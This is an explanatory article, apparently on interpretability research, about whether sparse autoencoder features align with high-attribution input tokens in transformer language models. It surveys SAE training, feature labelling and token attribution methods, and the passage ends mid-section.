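# Whether sparse autoencoder features align with high-attribution input tokens in language models

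## What sparse autoencoder features and input attributions are

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network that splits a language model's internal activations into many features, each active on only a small share of the text. An input attribution scores each word or word fragment in the model's input by its estimated influence on the model's output. Both are used in interpretability, the field that tries to explain how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Both can be shown as text with some words highlighted, either those where a feature is active or those with the highest attribution scores.

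People often interpret feature activations and input attributions together. Suppose a model recommends sending a meal back, a feature labelled "complaints" is active on one word of the prompt, and the same word has a high attribution score. Concluding that the model made its recommendation because it detected a complaint requires separate claims about where the feature is active, which words made it active, which words influenced the output, and whether the feature had any part in that influence. Some of these claims can be true while others are false, because language models move information from word to word as they compute.

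### How a transformer moves information between tokens

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes step by step how Pythia-70m, a small research model, works. Pythia-70m has six layers and a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens. The model looks up a vector for each token, called the token's embedding, which doesn't yet contain any information about the surrounding text.

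Each layer then adds something to the vector at each position. The running total is what Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream: the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Write $x_t^{(l)}$ for the residual-stream vector at position $t$ at the start of layer $l$. In notation close to that of *From Directions to Cones* (2025), a layer does two things:

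$$\tilde{x}_t^{(l)} = x_t^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}(x_1^{(l)}, \dots, x_t^{(l)})$$

$$x_t^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_t^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{x}_t^{(l)})$$

The attention step (Attn) takes in the vectors at position $t$ and at every earlier position. The MLP, a small feed-forward network, takes in only the vector at position $t$. Information about other tokens can therefore reach a position only through attention, and only from earlier positions. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at each position into logits, one number for each token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means the model assigns that token a higher probability of coming next.

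Attention consists of several heads that work in parallel. As Elhage and colleagues describe it, a head multiplies the vector at each position $s$ by a matrix $W_V$ to get a value vector $v_s$. It then computes a weighted sum $\sum_s A_{ts} v_s$, where the weights $A_{ts}$ come from comparing positions $t$ and $s$ and add up to one. Finally, it multiplies the sum by another matrix, $W_O$, and adds the result to the residual stream at position $t$. The weights determine which positions supply information to position $t$, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what information they supply.

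After a few layers, the vector at a word's position contains information about much more than that word. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) measured this mixing in BERT, an older model whose attention runs in both directions. The paper computed how sensitive each internal vector was to small changes in each input token, then calculated what share of the total came from the token at the vector's own position. The median share was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the twelfth and last. That token usually remained the largest single contributor, though in the last two layers another token contributed more at 30% of positions. These figures would differ in a model whose attention runs only backwards. They also describe whole vectors, whereas an SAE feature depends on a single direction within the vector, so a given feature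 may depend much more or much less on its own token than the median suggests.

### The sparse autoencoder

Researchers turned to SAEs because single neurons in a language model tend to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition: the model represents more properties than its vectors have dimensions, and so stores them as overlapping directions. An SAE is an attempt to recover those directions. It takes the vector $x_t$ from one layer at one position and computes

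$$a(t) = \sigma(W_{enc}\, x_t + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x}_t = b_{dec} + \sum_i a_i(t)\, d_i$$

Here $a_i(t)$ is the non-negative activation of feature $i$ at position $t$. Each feature has an encoder direction, a row of $W_{enc}$, which determines when the feature is active, and a decoder direction $d_i$, which it contributes to the rebuilt vector $\hat{x}_t$. There are many more features than dimensions in the vector.

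The activation function $\sigma$ sets most activations to zero. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists the common choices. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, TopK keeps only the $k$ largest values, and JumpReLU sets everything below a threshold to zero.

Training adjusts the weights to make the rebuilt vector accurate while keeping the activations sparse. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, minimised the average of

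$$\|x_t - \hat{x}_t\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i a_i(t)\, \|d_i\|$$

over a large body of text. The first term is the squared size of the reconstruction error, $\varepsilon_t = x_t - \hat{x}_t$. The second penalises activation, and the constant $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between the two. Without a penalty of this kind the network could rebuild its input perfectly and separate nothing.

Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructed vectors explained at least 65% of the variance in the originals. The remaining variance, up to 35%, is reconstruction error. Any information in that error can still affect the model's output, but no feature represents it.

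An SAE can work on activations other than the residual stream. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) describes the same method for the outputs of attention and MLP layers. In every case, the SAE receives only the vector at one position, so a feature can respond to context only if that vector already contains information about it.

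### How features get their labels

Training does not assign meanings to features, so researchers usually interpret a feature by running a large body of text through the model, collecting the passages where the feature is most active, and looking for what they share. Templeton and colleagues show examples from the top 20 passages for each feature, with shading to mark how active the feature is on each token. One of their best-known features is most active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and more weakly active on other bridges and tourist attractions. The team found that features generally become less specific as activation falls.

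When there are thousands of features or more, researchers use another language model to describe them. Cunningham and colleagues had GPT-4 write a description of a feature from sample passages. A model then used the description to predict the feature's activations on other text, and they scored the description by the correlation between predicted and actual activations. The scores for the first five features in one of their dictionaries were 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19, so some descriptions predict activations far better than others.

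Some features respond to little besides the highlighted token. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched 3.9 million features in six models for ones that respond to a single word. Across all twelve layers of GPT-2 Small, 364 features passed their strict test, equal to 1.48% of the features in one layer. For the larger Gemma-2-9B, the figure was 0.14%. These features are rare largely because the test requires the token to be a complete word. Without that rule, similar thresholds admit 4,227 features in GPT-2 Small. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) applies a looser measure to features that rank highly as candidates for "reasoning". Depending on the model, layer and dataset, between 30% and 78% of them had more than half of their total activation on 30 vocabulary tokens.

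Even a feature that is active on only one token can depend on the words before it. Cunningham and colleagues found a feature that is active almost only on apostrophes, but not on all of them. Other features are active on the apostrophes in "don't" and "won't", or in "I'll" and "they'll". The apostrophe is the same token each time, so the difference must come from the preceding words. A label that names only the highlighted token omits this context.

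Shu and colleagues describe a refinement that removes tokens from each top passage as long as the feature keeps at least half of its original activation. What remains is roughly the text needed to activate the feature. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, point out that a label drawn from activating passages still describes only when a feature is active, not how switching it off would change the model's computation.

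### Firing positions, driving tokens and high-attribution tokens

Three sets of tokens need separate names. Each set contains positions in a particular text, so two occurrences of the same word count separately.

The firing positions of feature $i$ are the positions where its activation is above zero:

$$F_i = \{\, t : a_i(t) > 0 \,\}$$

These are the tokens that a feature viewer highlights. Weak activations are less specific, so a study can reasonably use an activation threshold above zero, as long as it reports the threshold.

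The driving tokens, $D_i(t)$, are the input tokens that cause feature $i$ to be active at firing position $t$. To find them, one estimates how much the activation $a_i(t)$ depends on each token. One can replace a token and check whether the activation falls, or use a calculation such as direct feature attribution, which divides the activation among the positions that contributed to it. In a model where each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, every driving token is at or before $t$.

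The high-attribution tokens, $H_k(y)$, are the $k$ input tokens with the largest output attribution for a chosen output $y$. The output might be the logit of one possible next token, or the difference between two logits. A simple attribution score is the size of the gradient, meaning how fast $y$ changes as the token's embedding changes. Other formulas, such as integrated gradients, can rank the tokens differently and so give a different $H_k(y)$.

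An invented example shows how the sets can differ. For the prompt "The soup was awful, so we sent it", let $y$ be the logit for "back" as the next token. Suppose "awful" and "sent" have the highest attribution, so $H_2(y)$ contains just those two tokens. Four imaginary features might behave as follows.

| Imaginary feature | Fires on ($F_i$) | Driven by ($D_i$) | Fires on a high-attribution token? | Driven by a high-attribution token? |
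|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative judgement just given | the comma | "awful" | no | yes |
| Action taken as a result | "sent" | "so" | yes | no |
| The word "sent" | "sent" | "sent" | yes | yes |
| The word "soup" | "soup" | "soup" | no | no |

The negative-judgement feature fires on the comma because an attention head has carried information there from "awful". Replacing "awful" with "lovely" stops the feature from firing, even though the comma remains. The result feature fires on "sent", but it would fire equally on "took" or "gave" in the same position. It stops firing if "so" is changed to "and".

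Real models store information on commas. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, found a direction in the residual streams of GPT-2 and Pythia models that tracks positive and negative sentiment. It appeared on emotional words and on later commas, full stops and names with no sentiment of their own. Removing the direction in a test on film reviews eliminated 76% of the model's above-chance accuracy, and removing it only at commas eliminated 36%. They fitted this direction without an SAE, so the result is only indirect evidence about SAE features. But an SAE feature that picked up the same direction would fire on a comma even though an earlier adjective caused it to fire.

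### Two readings of the question

Alignment between SAE features and high-attribution tokens can thus mean two things. Under the firing reading, a feature aligns if it fires on tokens that matter to the output, so that $F_i$ overlaps with $H_k(y)$. Under the driving reading, it aligns if the tokens that make it fire also matter to the output, so that $D_i(t)$ overlaps with $H_k(y)$.

The firing reading is easier to check, since it needs only the feature's activations and one set of attribution scores. But it compares the output attribution of a token as it enters the model with a feature's activation on the vector at that position some layers later. The comma in the soup sentence might have almost no attribution as a token, while the vector at the comma carries information the prediction depends on. A negative answer under the firing reading can therefore mean only that the information has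 moved to another position. The driving reading avoids this problem by tracing the feature back to the input before comparing, but it requires a second attribution, which has its own errors.

Neither reading establishes that the feature affects the output. For small changes, the influence of token $s$ on the output through feature $i$ at position $t$ is a product:

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_i(t)} \cdot \frac{\partial a_i(t)}{\partial e_s}$$

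where $e_s$ is the embedding of token $s$. The right-hand factor is how strongly the token drives the feature. The left-hand factor reflects the feature's importance to the output. The gradient behind the token's output attribution is the sum of such products over all features and positions, plus whatever passes through the reconstruction error. *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability in Clinical Neuroscience* (2026) uses a chain of this sort to pass importance scores from features back to input tokens.

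If the left-hand factor is zero, the feature contributes nothing, however strongly a high-attribution token drives it. This could be true of the imaginary "sent" feature, which passes both tests in the table, because the word "sent" might influence "back" entirely through other features. Conversely, a token may have a low total score even though two of the features it acts through matter, because it raises the output through one and lowers it through the other.

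A feature's activation can be a poor guide to its importance. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet a prompt asking for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. They then ablated each active feature by setting it to zero, and measured the change in the logit for "Sacramento" relative to "Albany". Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effects. The feature for the Los Angeles Lakers, Bryant's team, ranked in the top five by effect but only 70th by activation. When they ranked features by a gradient-based estimate of importance instead, eight of the top ten were among the ten with the largest effects. They call the example somewhat cherry-picked, so the exact counts are weak evidence.

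The answer may also vary with depth. Liu and Deng compared features' encoder directions with the embeddings of input tokens, and their decoder directions with the vectors that produce output logits. In Llama-3.1-8B, many early-layer features aligned with recognisable input tokens and almost none with output tokens. By the final layer, more than half aligned with output tokens. An early feature that aligns with an input token probably fires on the token that drives it, but its effect on the output passes through many later layers. A late feature may affect the output almost directly, but the tokens that drive it could be anywhere earlier in the text.

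## Finding the input tokens that influence the model's output

A researcher defines the set of high-attribution tokens, $H_k(y)$, by choosing an output $y$, a scoring method and a way to reduce each token's result to one number, and then tests the ranking.

### Choosing the output to explain

Most studies explain a single next-token prediction, and the simplest quantity to attribute to the input tokens is the logit $z_c$ of a candidate token $c$. However, the softmax function that converts logits to probabilities depends only on the differences between them. An input token that raises every logit by the same amount therefore gets a high score for $z_c$ but has no effect on the prediction.

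The log-probability, $\log p_c = z_c - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$, takes the competing tokens into account. Its gradient is a weighted sum of the gradients of logit differences:

$$\nabla \log p_c = \sum_j p_j \, \nabla (z_c - z_j)$$

When the model is almost certain of $c$, every competitor has a tiny weight $p_j$ and the gradient nearly vanishes. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) give this as a reason to use the logit as the target in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*. They accept that a logit target misses parts of the model that help an answer by suppressing its competitors. For a response of several tokens, the usual target is the log-probability of the whole response, as in *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025).

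To study why a model favours one token over another, we can attribute the difference between their logits, $z_c - z_{c'}$, to the input tokens. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) uses this difference to study mistakes, for instance by comparing a comma with the word "and" as the next token.

The top-ranked input token can change depending on whether the target is a single logit or the difference between two. *DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) divides a logit among the input tokens so that their scores add up to it. For the prompt "The capital of France is" and the logit of "Paris", "capital" scores 8.94 and "France" 5.06. For the logit of "known", another possible continuation, the scores are 6.00 and 1.80. DePass splits up the model's final vector before using the target, so the scores for a logit difference are the differences between the scores for each logit. For "Paris"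 over "known", "France" scores 3.26 and "capital" 2.94. "Capital" drops to second because it also contributes more than "France" to the logit of "known".

### Deleting tokens

The most direct method removes token $s$ from the prompt $x$ and runs the model again:

$$\phi_s = y(x) - y(x_{\setminus s})$$

Leave-one-out measures a token's influence by removing the token and checking how much the model's output changes. It takes one extra forward pass (one run of the model from input to output) for each token. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses it as the reference for other methods. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes a variant called occlusion, which masks or replaces a token or a span of tokens. Neither method needs access to the model's internals.

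Researchers remove tokens in different ways. Jantsch and colleagues set the token's embedding to zero, You and colleagues hide the token from the attention heads, and *DMDIntel* (2026) replaces it with whitespace. All of these methods can produce inputs unlike the model's training text, so part of the change in $y$ may come from the unusual input rather than from the removed token.

Deletion also fails when tokens provide redundant evidence. If a review calls the soup "awful" and "disgusting", removing either word alone may leave the prediction unchanged. Both words then get a score near zero, even though removing them together would reverse the prediction.

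Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, deal with this by averaging a token's effect over every possible set of other tokens. With $N$ the set of all $n$ tokens and $y(S)$ the output when only the tokens in $S$ remain,

$$\phi_s = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{s\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[\,y(S \cup \{s\}) - y(S)\,\bigr]$$

In the soup review, "awful" now gets credit from the sets that lack "disgusting". The calculation takes $2^n$ forward passes for a prompt of $n$ tokens, which is about a million for 20 tokens. The average also includes the model's behaviour on many fragments that no one would write, and the formula doesn't give these less weight for being unnatural.

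In practice, researchers approximate each token's influence. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe a common approach, which is to delete random sets of tokens, record the probability of the original response each time, and fit a linear function that predicts this probability from which tokens remain. The function's coefficients serve as attribution scores. This approach assumes that the effects of tokens roughly add up, and the function must be refit for every prompt. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, can require a lot of computation on long texts.

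### Using gradients

A gradient method estimates the effect of every token at once. Gradient times input multiplies each token's embedding by the gradient of the output with respect to it:

$$\phi_s = e_s \cdot \frac{\partial y}{\partial e_s}$$

The formula requires one forward pass and one backward pass, which computes the gradients, regardless of the prompt's length. It would give the exact effect of setting an embedding to zero if the output were linear in that embedding, but language models are far from linear. Once several words have raised a prediction close to its maximum, a small change to any of them hardly affects it, so the gradient is small even for words the prediction depends on.

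Integrated gradients reduces this problem by averaging gradients along a straight line from a baseline input $e'$ to the real one:

$$\phi_s = (e_s - e'_s) \cdot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial y}{\partial e_s}\bigl(e' + \alpha\,(e - e')\bigr)\, d\alpha$$

The scores satisfy completeness, which means that they add up to the difference between the output on the real input and on the baseline:

$$\sum_s \phi_s = y(e) - y(e')$$

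A computer approximates the integral in integrated gradients with a sum over $m$ points, which takes about $m$ forward and backward passes. Gradient SHAP, a related method, also averages gradients over points between a baseline and the input.

The baseline matters as much as the formula. A common choice is the zero vector, but the line from zero to a real embedding passes through points that correspond to no word. Another option is a second prompt. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya et al., 2026) uses baselines of this kind to attribute outputs to internal parts of a model. If the prompt is "The capital of France is" and the baseline is "The capital of Italy is", $e_s - e'_s$ is zero for every token except "France", which receives the whole score. With a zero baseline, "capital" can also score highly.

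### Propagating relevance backwards

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output value, calls it relevance, and passes it back through the network layer by layer. Each layer hands on the total it receives. In a linear layer with inputs $x_i$ and weights $W_{ij}$, input $i$ gets a share of the relevance $R_j$ of each output $j$ in proportion to its contribution:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i W_{ij}}{\sum_k x_k W_{kj} + \varepsilon_j}\, R_j$$

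The small term $\varepsilon_j$ has the same sign as the sum beside it and prevents division by zero. A full calculation takes only one forward and one backward pass because, as *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) shows, LRP can take the form of the input multiplied by a modified gradient, with altered rules for the nonlinear steps.

Attention is harder to handle because a head multiplies attention weights $A_{ts}$ by value vectors $v_s$, and both depend on the input. You et al. compare two solutions. CP-LRP treats the attention weights as constants and sends all the relevance through the value vectors, so it assigns no relevance to a token that matters only because it directs attention elsewhere. AttnLRP splits the relevance equally between weights and values, then passes the weights' half back through the softmax. This accounts for such tokens but relies on a linear approximation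 of the softmax. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), some early versions of LRP for transformers left out more because they did not redistribute relevance through the MLP blocks.

You et al. show a flaw in the equal split using the function $y = x_1 x_2 x_3$ with inputs 2, 3 and 4, so $y = 24$. A network can multiply the first two numbers first or the last two first. The order changes the relevance scores but not the output or gradients. In the table below, the deletion and LRP scores are theirs, and the others follow from the formulas above with a baseline of zero.

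| Method | Cost for $n$ tokens | Scores for $x_1, x_2, x_3$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | $n + 1$ forward passes | 24, 24, 24 | 72 |
| Exact Shapley values | $2^n$ forward passes | 8, 8, 8 | 24 |
| Gradient times input | 1 forward, 1 backward | 24, 24, 24 | 72 |
| Integrated gradients | about $m$ forward, $m$ backward | 8, 8, 8 | 24 |
| LRP with equal splits | 1 forward, 1 backward | 6, 6, 12 or 12, 6, 6 | 24 |

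The deletion scores add up to 72 for an output of 24 because setting any one of the three inputs to zero removes all 24. Each score measures the effect of deleting one token separately, so adding the scores makes little sense when tokens interact.

AttnLRP also has this flaw in trained networks, where it can give different scores to two models that compute the same function. You et al. built two small image classifiers that differed only in the order of their multiplications. AttnLRP's scores for the two had a correlation of 0.79, while integrated gradients gave both the same scores. Real transformers apply a softmax between the multiplications, so this exact test doesn't apply to them.

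### Using attention weights

Attention weights require almost no extra computation, since the model already computes them. A researcher can average the weights from the last position to each token, either over all layers or in the last layer only. Attention rollout instead multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers, $\tilde{A}^{(l)} = A^{(l)} \tilde{A}^{(l-1)}$, to trace attention back to the input.

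Attention-based scores assume that a token's influence is proportional to the attention it receives. But a head can attend strongly to a position and copy nothing useful from it, because the value vector determines what information the head copies. The attention weights are also the same for every candidate output, so they cannot distinguish the input tokens that make "Paris" more likely from those that make "known" more likely.

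Cohen-Wang and colleagues found a way to keep the low cost and improve the accuracy. Their method, AT2, gives each head $h$ in each layer $l$ a coefficient $\theta_{lh}$ and scores a token by the weighted sum

$$\phi_s = \sum_{l,h} \theta_{lh}\, a_{lh}(s)$$

where $a_{lh}(s)$ is the attention that the head pays to token $s$, averaged over the response. They learn the coefficients once per model by predicting the effects of random deletions on a set of training examples. On new examples, AT2 performed about as well as methods that run many deletions for each prompt. Simple averaging was sometimes quite inaccurate. Attention weights evidently do contain information about influence, but only some heads provide it.

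### Splitting the forward pass by token

DePass tracks each input token's contribution forward through the model. The vector at each position starts as its token's embedding. Hong and colleagues then keep a separate component at every position for each of the $n$ input tokens, and pass these components through the layers with frozen attention. After the last layer, a token's score is the dot product of its component at the last position with the direction that produces the logit of $c$, and the scores add up to that logit. The same decomposition can trace an SAE feature's activation back to input tokens.

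The MLP layers need an extra rule, since an MLP neuron responds to the whole vector. DePass fixes each neuron's activation and divides its output among the components, using a softmax over how strongly each component matches the neuron's input direction. A softmax never returns zero, so even a component with no match receives a share. Hong and colleagues call the rule heuristic and justify it by its results. On Llama-2-7b-chat, deleting the top 10% of tokens changed the probability of the right answer by 80.8% with the softmax rule, and by 64.8% and 59.4% with two alternatives. Several ways of dividing the MLP's output add up exactly to the logit, so the individual scores aren't unique.

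One example uses the prompt "The artist lives in Berlin, the capital of". For the prediction "Germany", "capital" scores 5.27, "Berlin" 3.48, and "artist", the next highest, 1.14. If $k = 2$, the high-attribution tokens are "capital" and "Berlin", as most readers would expect. But agreement with readers' expectations is weak evidence about the model, so the scores still need to be tested.

### Reducing each result to one number

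A gradient method can produce a score for each of an embedding's hundreds or thousands of coordinates. The dot product in the formulas above adds these scores. The sum keeps its sign, so it separates tokens that raise the output from tokens that lower it, and it preserves completeness. Some researchers use the length of the score vector instead. Coordinate scores of 3 and −3 sum to zero but have a length of about 4.2, so a token can rank last by sum and near the top by length. Ranking by absolute value also brings in tokens that lower the output.

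When a word spans several tokens, researchers must also decide whether to score each token or the whole word. For the prompt "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is", Hong and colleagues report DePass scores of 2.00, 2.69 and 1.36 for the three pieces of the surname, a total of 6.05. When they treat the surname as one component from the beginning, it scores 4.12, because the MLP rule isn't additive. Comparisons with SAE features usually use single tokens, since features fire on tokens, but a word split into pieces may then miss the top $k$ even though the whole word would make it.

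Special tokens can also distort the ranking. In the "capital of France" example, the marker that opens every input receives 28% of the last layer's attention, about twice as much as any word. Jantsch and colleagues exclude such tokens from their deletion tests on factual prompts.

### Testing the ranking

No one has a list of the tokens a large model truly relied on, so researchers test a ranking by intervening on the input. Comprehensiveness measures how much the prediction suffers when they delete the highest-scoring tokens. Sufficiency measures how well it survives when they keep only those tokens. Hong and colleagues calculate both from the relative change in the probability of the correct answer $c$:

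$$\Delta p^{(K)} = \left| \frac{p(c \mid x) - p(c \mid \tilde{x}^{(K)})}{p(c \mid x)} \right|$$

Here $\tilde{x}^{(K)}$ is the prompt after deleting the top $K$% of tokens (comprehensiveness) or all the other tokens (sufficiency). A good ranking gives a large change in the first test and a small change in the second. A ranking can pass one test and fail the other. In the soup review, "awful" may be enough by itself for the right prediction, but deleting it changes nothing while "disgusting" remains.

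Hong and colleagues ran both tests on Llama-2-13b-chat with two datasets. Known_1000 contains factual prompts such as "Audible.com is owned by". Indirect object identification (IOI) contains short stories about two people in which the model must supply the right name, for example after "Eleanor wanted to give a watermelon to". They compared DePass with gradient times input, integrated gradients, gradient SHAP and three attention-based scores. For each method, they deleted varying numbers of tokens, joined the rest and ran the model on the new prompt.

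DePass had clearly higher comprehensiveness on both datasets. The methods had similar sufficiency, with the attention-based ones doing slightly better. Hong and colleagues suggest that most methods find the few essential tokens, while attention-based ones also preserve more of the sentence's structure. In their results for the smaller Llama-2-7b-chat on Known_1000, keeping only the 10% of tokens that DePass ranked highest changed the answer's probability by 97.8%, and keeping the top half still changed it by 81.6%. This suggests that a handful of words from a short factual prompt is seldom enough to recover the answer, which leaves the methods little room to differ on sufficiency.

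A later comparison by Jantsch and colleagues was less favourable to DePass. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they compared it with their own method, LTP, which passes the target backwards through the network. They replaced deleted tokens with zero vectors and combined the two tests into one total, where higher is better.

| Method | Known_1000 | SQuAD v2.0 (questions about a passage) | IMDb (film reviews) |
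|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Gradient times input | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Last-layer attention | 19.57 | 60.08 | 11.89 |
| Mean attention | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| DePass | 16.28 | 59.16 | −15.84 |
| LTP | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

On Known_1000, DePass did worse than two simple attention scores that it had beaten on comprehensiveness in the earlier study. On film reviews, where many words contribute to the sentiment, it did worse than a random ordering of the tokens. The model and the way of deleting tokens both changed between the studies, so these results show that DePass's advantage depends on the setting, but they don't refute the earlier result. DePass was also slow, taking 5,452 seconds on SQuAD v2.0, about as long as running the model separately for every token. LTP took 129 seconds.

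In both papers, the proposed method performed best, which is common in this literature and a reason for some caution. You et al., who had no new method to promote, compared existing methods in BERT by correlating each method's scores with deletion scores. They used short film-review sentences (SST) and the longer IMDb reviews. On SST, the correlations were 0.52 for CP-LRP, 0.22 for AttnLRP, 0.08 for attention rollout and −0.05 for integrated gradients. On IMDb, they were about 0.25 for both LRP methods and near zero for the others.

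A token ranking can be good even if it agrees poorly with the effects of single deletions. You et al. also deleted tokens cumulatively, once from the most relevant down and once from the least relevant up, and measured the gap between the two curves, where a larger gap is better. On IMDb the gap was 6.75 for CP-LRP and 6.36 for AttnLRP, but only 3.14 for the ranking by single-deletion scores. Long reviews are repetitive, so the effect of removing one word poorly predicts the effect of removing twenty. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* counted how many top-ranked tokens had to be removed before a language model stopped making a wrong prediction. Across 60 failures, the average was 1.7 for AttnLRP and 2.0 for CP-LRP. Both methods succeeded in every case, while plain gradients failed in some.

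Differences between the tests make results hard to compare across papers. When the most relevant tokens are deleted first, *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) counts a higher value as better, while You and colleagues count a lower one as better. Some newer tests delete each token with a probability that depends on its score. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that a method with larger average scores keeps more of the text in these tests, and can look better for that reason alone. Cohen-Wang and colleagues avoid relying only on the top tokens by deleting random sets of tokens and checking whether the summed scores predict which deletions do more harm.

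### How much the top tokens change

Hong and colleagues published scores from several methods for the prompt "The capital of France is". The third column of numbers below contains the results of the subtraction described earlier. The integrated gradients and attention scores are shares of a total.

| Token | DePass, "Paris" | DePass, "known" | DePass, "Paris" minus "known" | Integrated gradients, "Paris" | Integrated gradients, "known" | Last-layer attention, either target |
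|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening marker | −0.30 | 0.09 | −0.39 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| The | 1.20 | 1.91 | −0.71 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| capital | 8.94 | 6.00 | 2.94 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.14 |
| of | 1.02 | 1.41 | −0.39 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| France | 5.06 | 1.80 | 3.26 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| is | 1.20 | 1.41 | −0.21 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.15 |

With $k = 2$ and "Paris" as the target, DePass selects "capital" and "France", while integrated gradients selects "capital" and "of". Attention gives the words nearly equal scores. An SAE feature that fires only on "France" would align with the high-attribution tokens under DePass but not under integrated gradients, even though the feature and the model are the same.

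Integrated gradients surely misses something here, since the model could hardly answer "Paris" without "France". Other cases are harder to judge. In a prompt that pairs fruits with colours and ends with "apple:", DePass gives the first token of "purple" the highest score for "red" and "apple" the second highest, while integrated gradients puts 98% of its score on an earlier colon. Hong and colleagues take this as a sign that gradient methods miss meaningful words. But the colon could carry real information about the pattern of the list, and a reader's sense of which words are meaningful doesn't establish which tokens influenced the model. On a dataset of hateful posts, *DMDIntel* reports that integrated gradients concentrated on a few explicit slurs and overlooked words that mattered because of their context.

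### What attribution can and cannot establish

Doubts about these methods began with image classifiers. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposed comparing a trained model's attribution maps with those for the same model after randomising its weights. If the maps hardly change, the method can't be explaining what the model learned. A second test makes the same comparison with a model trained on randomly shuffled labels. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two of the tested methods fully passed, and that numerical measures sometimes found differences between maps that looked alike. Guided backpropagation, which alters the gradient rules to produce sharper images, became a standard example of failure. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) still lists it as independent of the model's parameters.

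*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replied that the original tasks had confounded the result. If an image contains one object, a random model and a trained one may both respond to its outline. When the images contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation and ordinary gradients both passed. An attribution must still depend on the model it explains, but passing the test is little evidence that the top-ranked tokens are the right ones.

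*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that, for reasonably flexible models, attribution methods that are complete and linear can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves. A method is linear if its scores for a sum of two models are the sums of its scores for each model. Integrated gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear.

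For a function of one input, completeness makes the attribution score equal the output's total change from the baseline, but the score doesn't show how the output would respond to a small change in the input. For example, $f(x) = x$ and $g(x) = 4x - 3x^2$ both equal 0 at a baseline of 0 and 1 at an input of 1, so completeness requires a score of 1 for each. But increasing $x$ slightly from 1 raises $f$ and lowers $g$.

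The theorem shows that these methods can fail, but not how often they do in trained language models. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out. Arora and colleagues make a similar case for their own method, which learns an ordering of internal components by optimising a stated goal. They argue that the theorem doesn't apply to it because the ordering need not satisfy completeness. Bilodeau and colleagues' advice is easy to follow for input tokens, because once a method that needs little compute has proposed a top $k$, deleting or replacing those tokens takes only a few more runs.

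Even a direct deletion test can be misleading when the model already knows the information in the text. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) gives the example of a passage from a software manual that supports the correct answer. If the model learned the same fact in training, removing the passage changes nothing and its score is close to zero. The paper compares how four attribution methods ranked passages before and after a model was trained on the relevant material. For Llama 3 8B, agreement between the two rankings ranged from 0.36 to 0.43, on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives most weight to the top ranks.

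Trinh and colleagues count this as a failure, because a passage that supports the answer should keep its score. That is reasonable if the aim is to find evidence for a reader to check. But the comparison with SAE features concerns which text influenced the output, and for that purpose a low score is correct, since the model would have given the same answer without the passage. A feature may still fire strongly on the passage and represent its content accurately.

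## Finding the input tokens that make a feature fire

Attribution methods can explain any number a language model computes, including a feature's activation. To find the driving tokens $D_i(t)$, a researcher chooses a feature $i$ and one position $t$ where it fires, then divides that activation among the input tokens. A feature that fires at several positions in a sentence may have different driving tokens at each one.

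### Using the value before the threshold

The usual target is the pre-activation, which is the value the SAE computes before its activation function sets most features to zero:

$$u_i(t) = w_i \cdot x_t + b_i$$

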